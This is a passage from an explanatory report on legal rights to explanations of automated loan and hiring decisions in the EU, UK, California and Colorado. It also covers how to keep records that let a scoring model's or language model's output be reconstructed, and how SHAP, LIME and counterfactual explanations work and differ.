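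In the loan case, the software company's contract might forbid the bank to reveal anything about the model. The bank would still have to show the authority what it was withholding from the applicant, and could not rely on the clause alone. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy. This seems a sensible compromise for a dispute that reaches an authority, provided the authority has people who can understand the model. It is much less useful to an applicant who receives a letter citing a trade secret and gives up.

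The Court did not suggest that every scoring method is a trade secret. Under the EU directive that defines the term, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A bank would struggle to show that the mere fact that it considers income and debts meets that definition.

### The Dutch draft on what an explanation must contain

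The CJEU left open how much detail is enough. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidelines on this on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation in the draft. An organisation gives a general one to everybody, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data it may use and their overall weight. It gives a specific one on request, covering:

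- the personal data that counted as factors in this decision
- how much weight each factor had, and intermediate results such as scores
- how the data relate to the outcome

According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the organisation must normally reply within a month. It may take two more months for a complex request if it tells the person about the extension within the first month.

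This is more demanding than what the CJEU expressly required, and it comes fairly close to the step-by-step description that the Court thought too long. The AP's solution is a layered explanation, in which the person first gets a short overview of the decision, her rights and the data that mattered most, and can click through to the rest.

The draft also advises against wording such as "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and recommends saying plainly that the size of the requested loan had the most effect. It cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear. An applicant who reads that her debts "may have affected" her score doesn't learn whether they did.

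In a Finnish case mentioned in the draft, a man whose loan application was automatically rejected asked for an explanation and found out that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. That specific answer was enough to show that sex and language had affected the decision, without figures for other applicants.

On secrecy, the draft follows the CJEU and adds some practical duties. A general worry about commercial interests or about applicants gaming the system doesn't justify withholding information. If the organisation limits its explanation, it has to tell the person that it has done so and why, and that she can complain to the AP or go to court.

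The most controversial part concerns opaque models. A simple model is easy to explain. In the AP's example, a model predicts that a house in Groningen costs €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can see that an extra square metre adds €5,000 to the predicted price. For more complex models, an organisation can estimate how much each factor contributed or look for changes that would have reversed the outcome. The AP warns that neither technique yet explains a decision completely enough, so the organisation may have to add other information.

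The AP finds that no technique yet seems to provide a sufficient explanation for the most opaque models. It also rejects having a language model explain itself. Before deploying an opaque model, an organisation must therefore work out whether it will be able to meet its duties. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this suggests that lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model may be "practically impossible".

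The same article objects that the law generally doesn't require a perfect technical reconstruction, and that a business can still explain the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it tested the model and what human review is available. This is right, and an organisation should disclose those things. But most of them would be identical for every applicant, and the CJEU requires an explanation of how the controller used this person's data to reach this result. A bank that could offer only its policies and test results would probably not meet that requirement. It could avoid the problem by using a simpler model for the decision, or by having an employee make it on grounds the employee can state.

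The AP's position could still change. It closed its consultation on 26 May 2026 and, according to the notice for a workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, planned to publish the guidance later in the year. The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, including to the rules on automated decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

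### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a decision isn't solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, so the loan applicant could use Article 86 even if an officer considered her file properly before refusing her. The article sets no deadline for the reply, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

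It is not entirely clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, gave 2 August 2026 as its start date. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

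Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats 2 August 2026 as the starting date for whatever the Omnibus didn't postpone. The right to an explanation has therefore probably applied since 2 August 2026.

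Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. The applicant could answer that the Act already lists the high-risk uses. She could add that the postponement gave companies more time to build compliant systems, which they don't need in order to describe a decision they have already made. Her argument seems better, but a court would have to settle it.

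The postponement means that a person may be entitled to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision before the Act requires anyone to tell her that a system was used. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this among the duties with a grace period. The GDPR already requires the controller to tell the person if the decision was fully automated, but if an officer signed it, she may have to guess whether AI was involved.

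### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since loosened some of them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, unless the decisions use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, which has not loosened its rules on automated recruitment.

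People keep the right to challenge such a decision and request human review. The Information Commissioner's Office consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about these duties. It expects employers to tell candidates how they use automation in recruitment, and thinks general information or a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough.

The change probably matters less to the loan applicant than to a jobseeker. Under the old rules, a bank could often argue that it needed an automated decision to enter into a contract, which was already a permitted ground. The applicant can still ask for her data and for information about the logic behind the decision, and the bank must normally reply within a month. UK courts don't have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU, but she could cite it as a sensible reading of nearly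 identical wording.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

California and Colorado both have rules due to apply from 1 January 2027. When a loan officer looks at a score and usually follows it, which laws cover the decision depends on how much the-score contributes to it. The GDPR applies if the decision is solely automated, California's rules if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, and Colorado's if it materially influences one. Even genuine human review therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Colorado's rules. Connecticut has a similarly wide law for employment.

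In California, a business must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, such as one about employment, housing or financial services. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic that led to their output and how it used that output, generally within 45 days, though it may leave out trade secrets. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) adds that people can opt out of the technology in some cases. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who understands the output and can change the decision. Mondaq warns employers that the separate exceptions for hiring remove only the opt-out, so job applicants can still ask for information about the output.

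A refused borrower may get less from this than the mention of financial services suggests, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exemption can include much of what a bank collects for a loan application. In California, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is often a better route for her.

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that had not yet taken full effect. If a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can then ask for certain personal data, have mistakes corrected, and request meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and limitations, so a deployer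 such as a bank would find it harder to claim that its supplier had given it no information.

Colorado may not be able to enforce this at first. The US Department of Justice intervened in a lawsuit against the original law, and on 27 April 2026 the court entered an agreed order that also covers the replacement. The order bars Colorado's Attorney General from investigating or acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, and the state had scheduled a hearing on those regulations for 26 October 2026. Because the order applies according to the date of the violation, the Attorney General might never be able to act against a bank that ignores the law in January 2027. The applicant can still ask, because the law itself remains valid.

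### A letter to the bank

Many people don't know that they can ask. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention. The loan applicant could send something like this:

> I applied for a loan on [date], reference [number], and you refused me on [date]. Please answer these questions. (1) Which data about me did you use, and where did each item come from? Please send me a copy. (2) What were the main reasons for the refusal? Please name the factors that counted against me, not just my score and your cut-off. (3) One of the debts listed under my name is not mine. What would my score have been without it, and would you have lent to me? (4) What part did the score play in the decision, and did an employee consider my application before you refused it? (5) Will someone with the authority to change the decision please correct the debt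 and look at my application again? If you withhold anything, please tell me what it is, your legal ground for withholding it, and where I can complain.

The table shows roughly what she could compel under each regime.

| Regime | 1. Data | 2. Reasons | 3. Effect of the debt | 4. Role of the score | 5. New human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | A copy of the credit report, from the agency | Yes | No | No | No, but the agency must investigate the debt |
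| GDPR | Yes | Yes, if solely automated | Probably, if solely automated | Whether the decision was automated | Yes, if solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The main elements | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| UK | Yes | Yes, if solely automated | Arguable, if solely automated | Whether the decision was automated | Yes, if solely automated |
| California, from 2027 | Yes, unless exempt | The logic behind the output, unless exempt | Doubtful | Yes, unless exempt | Only if the bank offers an appeal in place of the opt-out |
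| Colorado, from 2027 | Certain data | Not clearly | No | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

She should ask all five questions wherever she lives, since the bank may answer more than the law requires. Question 3 is the most useful to her and the hardest to force the bank to answer. Even under the GDPR, the bank could give another kind of explanation instead, if it were clear enough. She has a better chance of an answer if she asks about one named debt, because the bank can run the model again without that debt, which reveals very little about the model. The bank can only do this if it has kept the decision record.

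## Keeping the records needed to reconstruct an output

Suppose the applicant writes to the bank four months after the refusal. By then the credit reference agency has deleted the false debt and the software company has replaced its model. The bank enters her details again and gets a score of 641 instead of 560. This doesn't show whether the debt caused the refusal, because both the data and the model have changed. If the bank had kept the old inputs and the old model, it could have run them again with only the debt removed. A score of 635 would have shown that the debt lowered her score by 75 points and led to the refusal.

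Answering any later question about an output depends on what records were kept. An analyst can't explain a score without the model that produced it. An employee reviewing a loan refusal needs to know what the first loan officer saw, and a court needs a record that nobody has altered since. The applicant's rights under the GDPR may also depend on whether the record shows that a human really considered her file.

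### A record for a scoring model

For this refusal, the decision record might look like this, with the inputs exactly as the model received them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, 3 March 2026, 14:07 |
| Inputs as used | Monthly income £2,400; debts £11,300, including one of £6,200; years at address 0 |
| Source of each input | Income and address: application form. Debts: credit reference agency, file received 14:06 |
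| Changes on the way | "Years at address" was blank, and the contractor's code entered 0 |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the fingerprint of the model file |
| Cut-off | 620, approved by the credit committee, in force since 1 January |
| Output | 560 |
| Human action | Officer opened the file at 15:20 and confirmed the refusal at 15:21, with no reason entered |
| Result | Refusal letter sent 4 March, with a stored copy |

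A fingerprint (or hash) is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint changes too, so an investigator can use it to check that the bank has handed over the right model.

The applicant left a box blank, but the model received a zero, which it may have treated as a sign of risk. Someone who had only the application form would have missed this possible cause of the low score. The times in the human action row are also useful, because an officer who spent one minute on the file probably didn't check whose debt it was.

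### A record for a language model or agent

The record for a language model needs more fields because more things affect the output. These include the system instructions (text from the deployer telling the model how to behave), any documents retrieved for it, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects its choice of words. For an agent, they also include tool calls, which are requests to other software to look something up or do something.

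In the earlier mortgage example, where the broker's agent entered a monthly income as an annual one, the bank's record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and authority | Assess application M-2091; may reject without staff approval; permission given by the head of mortgages |
| Model | Requested: the provider's "latest" version. Returned: the version dated 14 May 2026 |
| System instructions | Version 31, full text stored |
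| Input | Form and bank statements from the broker's agent, received 09:12, stored as received |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 8, section 3: minimum annual income £18,000 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature requested: 0. Temperature applied: unknown |
| Tool call 1 | Read form. Response: annual income £3,100 |
| Tool call 2 | Send rejection letter. Response: sent 09:13 |
| Output | Full text of the letter |
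| Human action | None before the letter went out |

This record shows where the wrong figure came from and that the bank's agent had the statements but never opened them, neither of which a log containing only the letter would show.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each step separately, with the intended action, the request to the tool and the tool's response. If one entry covers a plan, three tool calls and an edit, nobody can tell which of them went wrong. The guide also warns that asking a model to come up with a reason afterwards is different from recording what it did.

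The deployer should store the retrieved text that actually went into the model. A log of retrieved documents could list the right document even if the model never received the passage containing the answer. In an internal test of their own system, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) found that this passage dropped out before it reached the model in 118 of 221 selected cases. Their paper, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, proposes an open format for records that link each claim in an answer to its evidence.

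Records of sampling settings can also be wrong, because the provider may not apply the settings the deployer requests. The main setting is temperature, and a temperature of 0 tells the model always to choose the most probable next word. A bank could request and log "temperature 0" in good faith even though the provider never applied it. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting the temperature for its reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. The same study found that OpenAI rejects the setting when a customer calls its reasoning models directly, but that the call succeeds through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature.

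When a detail isn't known, it is better to write "unknown" than to guess. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) includes a table of its model calls that lists the model requested, the model returned and the time, and marks the providers' undisclosed defaults as unknown. Ozturk and Aydiner's format also requires a reason for each missing measurement, so that a reader can't mistake a gap for a zero.

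### Reviewability

A bank's record of a decision doesn't show why the bank bought the model, who argued for a cut-off of 620, or whether anyone tested the contractor's code. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, proposes "reviewability", in which an organisation keeps records of the whole process, including human and organisational steps such as these, so that someone can later review a single decision or the process as a whole.

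The idea comes from judicial review, in which English courts examine how public officials made their decisions. The court asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, avoided any appearance of bias, and made the decision instead of handing it to somebody else. It usually doesn't ask whether the result was right. A reviewer can ask most of these questions about an automated decision without understanding the model's mathematics. The false debt would fail the test of accurate facts, and an officer who confirms every score within a minute has arguably handed the decision to the software.

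Cobbe, Lee and Singh don't claim that banks should have to meet the legal standards for public bodies. They borrow the habit of looking at the whole process, which they divide into four stages:

- **Commissioning:** why the bank wanted a model, what risks it assessed, and what its contract lets it demand from the supplier.
- **Model building:** where the training data came from, which inputs the developers chose or dropped, and how they defined and tested accuracy and fairness.
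- **Decision-making:** the inputs and outputs, what the screen showed staff, what they did, and what followed.
- **Investigation:** who audited the system, what they found, what the bank changed, and what it disclosed to whom.

The decision-making records have to show what actually happened. A manual may require officers to read every file, while the log shows them closing files after a minute.

The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't specify which records to keep. It calls for whatever is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the likely reviewer. This is sensible, because a hospital and a lender need different records, but it leaves much of the choice to the organisation under review. A lender that expects criticism, for example, has a reason to decide that few records are proportionate.

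*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models and is more specific about what to record. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later find that the mortgage was unsuitable for him. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and emails.

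Their solution is a single log in time order that staff can add to but not rewrite, and in which any tampering is visible. It stores approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, next to technical events such as a new model version. They provide open-source code for it. The log is meant to work across companies through shared identifiers, which would help in the mortgage example, where the broker and the bank each hold only part of the records.

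Keeping the records needed to reconstruct an output may be the hardest part of interrogability to achieve. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that logging in general is mature, but that there is no standard format for recording how a system produced a particular output. If a broker's log and a bank's log name the same application differently, somebody has to match them by hand. The paper's own framework assumes that a human reviews an output before anyone acts on it, so for agents it would have to attach records to actions as well as text.

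### Running a language model again

An investigator can check the scoring model's record by running the same file on the same inputs, which should return 560 again. This check often fails with a language model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore differ by chance. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the text is the same every time.

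For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

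This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add. A machine that kept three would calculate 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up the sums, so other people's requests can very slightly change a token's probability. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is most probable. The rest of the output may then differ too, because the model calculates each new token from the text so far.

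A small chance of a difference at each token adds up over a long answer. If each token repeats with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that a text of 500 tokens repeats in full is:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

So about 39% of reruns would differ somewhere, even though each token has a 99.9% chance of repeating. For 1,000 tokens, the length used in the Feynman test, the probability of a full repeat falls to 37%. Repeats were much rarer in the test itself. No single text made up more than 7.8% of the outputs, so a rerun would match an earlier run less than 8% of the time.

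The sum is a simplification because the risk varies between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A long answer with no tokens in that middle range could therefore repeat more reliably than a short answer with several.

A deployer that runs its own model can make the arithmetic repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The method was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. A bank that rents a model over the internet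 depends on its provider to offer something similar.

Different wording may not matter to the person affected, though. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same task three times, and its success rate was close to 96% each time, even though the content of its output could vary. To investigate a disputed decision, the investigator should rerun the case many times and count the decisions. If the bank's agent rejects the mortgage application in 198 of 200 runs, the original rejection was typical. If it rejects the application in only three, the applicant was unlucky, and the bank has to explain why it left the decision to chance.

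### Silent updates and retired models

A rerun also requires the original model, and a deployer that rents a model can't be sure it is still using the same one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities it returned for the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed.

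They found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. Nearly all affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. But no provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It costs an estimated $0.14 a year per service, but it only works where the provider reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's ordinary text output.

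A deployer could use such monitoring to record, for example, that the service appeared to change two days before a decision. It wouldn't learn what had changed. The model's weights may have stayed the same, since a provider can also alter system instructions or safety filters. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of Grok on X had three incidents in 2025 involving modified system instructions, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees.

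Recording a model's name may not be enough to identify the version that produced an output. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and services of nine model providers. DeepSeek's customers could keep requesting "deepseek-chat" while the model behind that name went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers also offer dated or numbered versions, and a deployer should request and record one of those. But none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering is the one described in the provider's safety documents, so anyone relying on the recorded version has to trust the provider.

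Providers also retire old versions. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's service still listed it until 10 September. An investigator who found the model gone from Anthropic's service in May could still have tried Amazon, though the same model can behave differently on another company's servers. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) had planned to test a model in September 2026, but the model's host shut it down before the tests began.

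A deployer should therefore know when its model will be retired, and run any tests for open complaints before then. For important decisions, it may be better off using a model whose files it can keep. Replicate, a hosting company, comes close to this because it identifies each model version with a fingerprint and keeps old versions available. Once a model is gone, the record can still show the system's inputs and outputs, but nobody can test what it would have done with different inputs.

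### Proving which model the bank used without revealing it

A rerun by the bank won't reassure an applicant who distrusts the bank. It could give her the model to run herself, but that would expose the software company's product. Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), propose using two cryptographic tools to get round this. In the loan case, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Before it considers any applications, the bank combines the model file, the cut-off and a long random number, computes a fingerprint of the whole, and publishes it. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the bank can't later find a different model that matches it.
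2. When it refuses the applicant, the bank tells her which inputs it used and what it decided.
3. The bank then computes a zero-knowledge proof, which is a piece of data that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the model and cut-off behind the published fingerprint, applied to these inputs, lead to a refusal.
4. The applicant or an ombudsman runs a public checking program on the proof, the fingerprint, the inputs and the decision. If the bank had used another model or a special cut-off for her, the check would fail.

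Because every applicant can check against the same fingerprint, the bank can't secretly apply different rules to different people. If a court is allowed to see the model, the bank can give it the model and the random number instead of the proof. The court's expert then computes the fingerprint from them and compares it with the published one.

The check shows whether the bank changed its rules afterwards or for this applicant, but not whether the decision was right. A refusal based on somebody else's debt would pass, and so would a discriminatory model that the bank applied consistently.

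These proofs also take a lot of computation for language models, which make billions of calculations for every token, far more than a scoring model does. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The proof itself was only about 200 kilobytes. If each proof took five minutes, a bank that gave 10,000 answers a day would need about 35 machines producing proofs around the clock. TOPLOC, an alternative from 2025 that needs less computation, checks fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations instead, but it still needs the provider's co-operation. For now, a commitment that an expert can open in private is probably the realistic option for a large model. If the model is rented, only the provider can make that commitment.

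### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under the Omnibus, these duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

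The EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For credit scoring, the Act gives the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but does not list inputs, cut-offs or human actions as required contents. A provider might therefore comply with the Act while keeping logs that aren't enough to reconstruct an applicant's score.

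The six-month minimum is also short compared with how long a dispute can last. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract went on for more than five years. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months could easily do so before a complaint reaches court, and the court may then treat the missing logs as evidence.

### How much to keep

A scoring model's records take up too little space for storage to be much of a reason not to keep them. The record above would take a kilobyte or two, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Text from a language model takes more space but is often manageable. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies buying insurance, kept the full prompt and raw response for its more than 260,000 model-backed decisions. The records were detailed enough to show that in a single case a fixed rule had replaced the model's answer because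 the model hadn't produced a usable one. Records for agents are harder to store, since an agent may read thousands of pages to complete one task.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The mortgage record contains someone's bank statements, and a hospital's equivalent would contain a patient's medical history. A thief could steal such records, and the police might want them. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Cobbe, Lee and Singh add that recording everything can make a system less transparent, because reviewers can't find what matters.

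Deleting the record protects the applicant's privacy but takes away her ability to challenge the refusal, and she would probably rather have the choice. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record, including the inputs as used, for as long as she can bring a complaint, and to delete bulky attachments sooner. The bank should restrict who can open the records and log each time somebody does. If it deletes or withholds something, the record should show this, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. Once she complains, the bank should stop deleting anything connected with the case, including the old version of the model.

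## Explaining one output of a scoring model and checking the explanation

If the bank kept the decision record and the old model, an analyst can work out what counted against the applicant. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model has only three inputs:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 5 × years of credit history

Income is in thousands of pounds a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repaying debts. The applicant's values are 30, 40 and 4, so her score is 600 + 60 − 120 + 20 = 560.

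To say what lowered a score, the analyst needs another score to compare it with. Debt is the only input that takes points away, so if she relied on the formula alone, she would give debt as the reason for every refusal. Someone with an income of £5,000, no credit history and a debt ratio of only 5% would score 595, and the bank would tell him that he had too much debt.

### Shapley values

A feature attribution divides one output among the inputs, giving each a positive or negative share. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the inputs are the team members, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score.

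She starts with the comparison person's inputs and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so she repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For input i, the share is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that she has already replaced, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score after those replacements. The sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

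The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose another lender starts everyone at 640 points and deducts 20 for an income below £35,000, 30 for a debt ratio above 35%, and a further 40 for having both. The comparison person has neither problem and scores 640. The applicant has both and scores 550.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 640 to 620: −20 | 620 to 550: −70 |
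| Debt first | 610 to 550: −60 | 640 to 610: −30 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −40 | −50 |

The shares add up to −90, which is the whole gap, and each input gets half of the extra 40-point deduction. But the applicant can't use them to predict what would happen if she solved only one of the problems. If the cut-off is 620, solving the debt problem would get her the loan, because her score would rise to 620. If she relied on debt's share of −50, she would expect a score of only 600 and a refusal.

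With twenty inputs there are about a million groups to try, so the software usually takes a sample.

### The comparison group changes the main reason

The inputs in the bank's own model don't interact, so the order makes no difference. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the comparison group's average. Compared with the average applicant, income's share is 2 × (30 − 40) = −20.

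| Comparison group | Income, debt ratio, history | Score | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 40, 30, 8 | 630 | −20 | **−30** | −20 |
| Average approved applicant | 60, 28, 9 | 681 | **−60** | −36 | −25 |
| Average long-standing customer | 35, 35, 15 | 640 | −10 | −15 | **−55** |

The bank can therefore tell her that the main reason for her score was her debts, her income or her short credit history. Each of these statements is correct for the same model and score.

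*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a problem with explaining how an applicant's salary affected a loan decision. The model can't score an applicant without a salary figure, so the analyst has to compare the applicant's salary with another one, and it is unclear which one to use.

Their answer draws on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They are selective, because people expect one or two causes and not the complete list. They are also social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener believes and wants to know. On this view, a list of shares isn't much of an explanation until somebody finds out what the applicant is asking and picks the shares that answer it.

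If she asks why the bank refused her when it lends to other people, comparing her with applicants who scored just over 620 would answer her question better than comparing her with all approved applicants. Approved applicants scored 681 on average, 61 points more than they needed, and their high incomes make hers look like the main problem, although plenty of people may get loans on £35,000. The bank should tell her which group it used, because "your income was the main reason" means little unless she knows who she was compared with.

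### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, describes how the model behaves for people very similar to the applicant. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her file, runs the model on each, and looks for a simple weighted sum that gives nearly the same scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as finding the simple model g that minimises:

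Σ [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model and x′ is an altered copy of the file. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, so g has to be most accurate for those copies. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in LIME is the number of inputs that g uses. The weights in g are the explanation.

For the bank's model, LIME would return weights close to 2, −3 and 5, because the model is already a weighted sum. Credit history now gets the largest weight, but only because the bank counts it in years. In months, its weight would be about 0.4. LIME software can rescale the inputs to avoid this, but its weights would still measure how steeply the score changes with each input near the applicant's values, whereas Shapley values measure how much each input contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and someone else's.

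LIME's explanation also depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original. The second lender deducts points once the debt ratio passes 35%. Debt appears to have no effect if the software tries only ratios between 38% and 42%, all of which are above 35%, but it appears important if the software tries ratios from 20% to 60%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to scientific models like Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer knows roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but a loan applicant who receives a list of weights doesn't know where the approximation behind it fails. They think she should also learn which cases the approximation covers and why somebody chose it.

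### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation involves no approximation. It names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it in one run. Wachter and colleagues proposed looking for the smallest such change. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the formula:

arg min over c, max over λ: λ × ( f(c) − T )² + d(c, x)

Here x is the applicant's real data, c is the altered data, T is the target score and d measures the distance between c and x. Increasing the factor λ raises the penalty for missing the target, so the search finds the nearest c that reaches it.

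The applicant needs 60 more points. She would have reached 620 with any of these changes:

- a debt ratio of 20% instead of 40%
- an income of £60,000 instead of £30,000
- an income of £36,000 and a debt ratio of 24%
- 16 years of credit history instead of four, which would mean waiting 12 years

Which change is the smallest depends on how the software measures distance. If it measures each change in proportion to her current figures, the debt change is smaller, because her debt ratio would halve while her income would have to double. If it instead compares each change with the usual difference between applicants, say £20,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt ratio, the income change is smaller, because it is 1.5 times the usual difference while the debt change is twice it.

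In practice the bank or its software supplier chooses the measure and which results to print. The applicant might give up if the bank tells her she would have needed £60,000. If it mentions her debt ratio instead, she will probably look through her debts and find the one that isn't hers. Removing that debt lowers her ratio to 15% and raises her score to 635.

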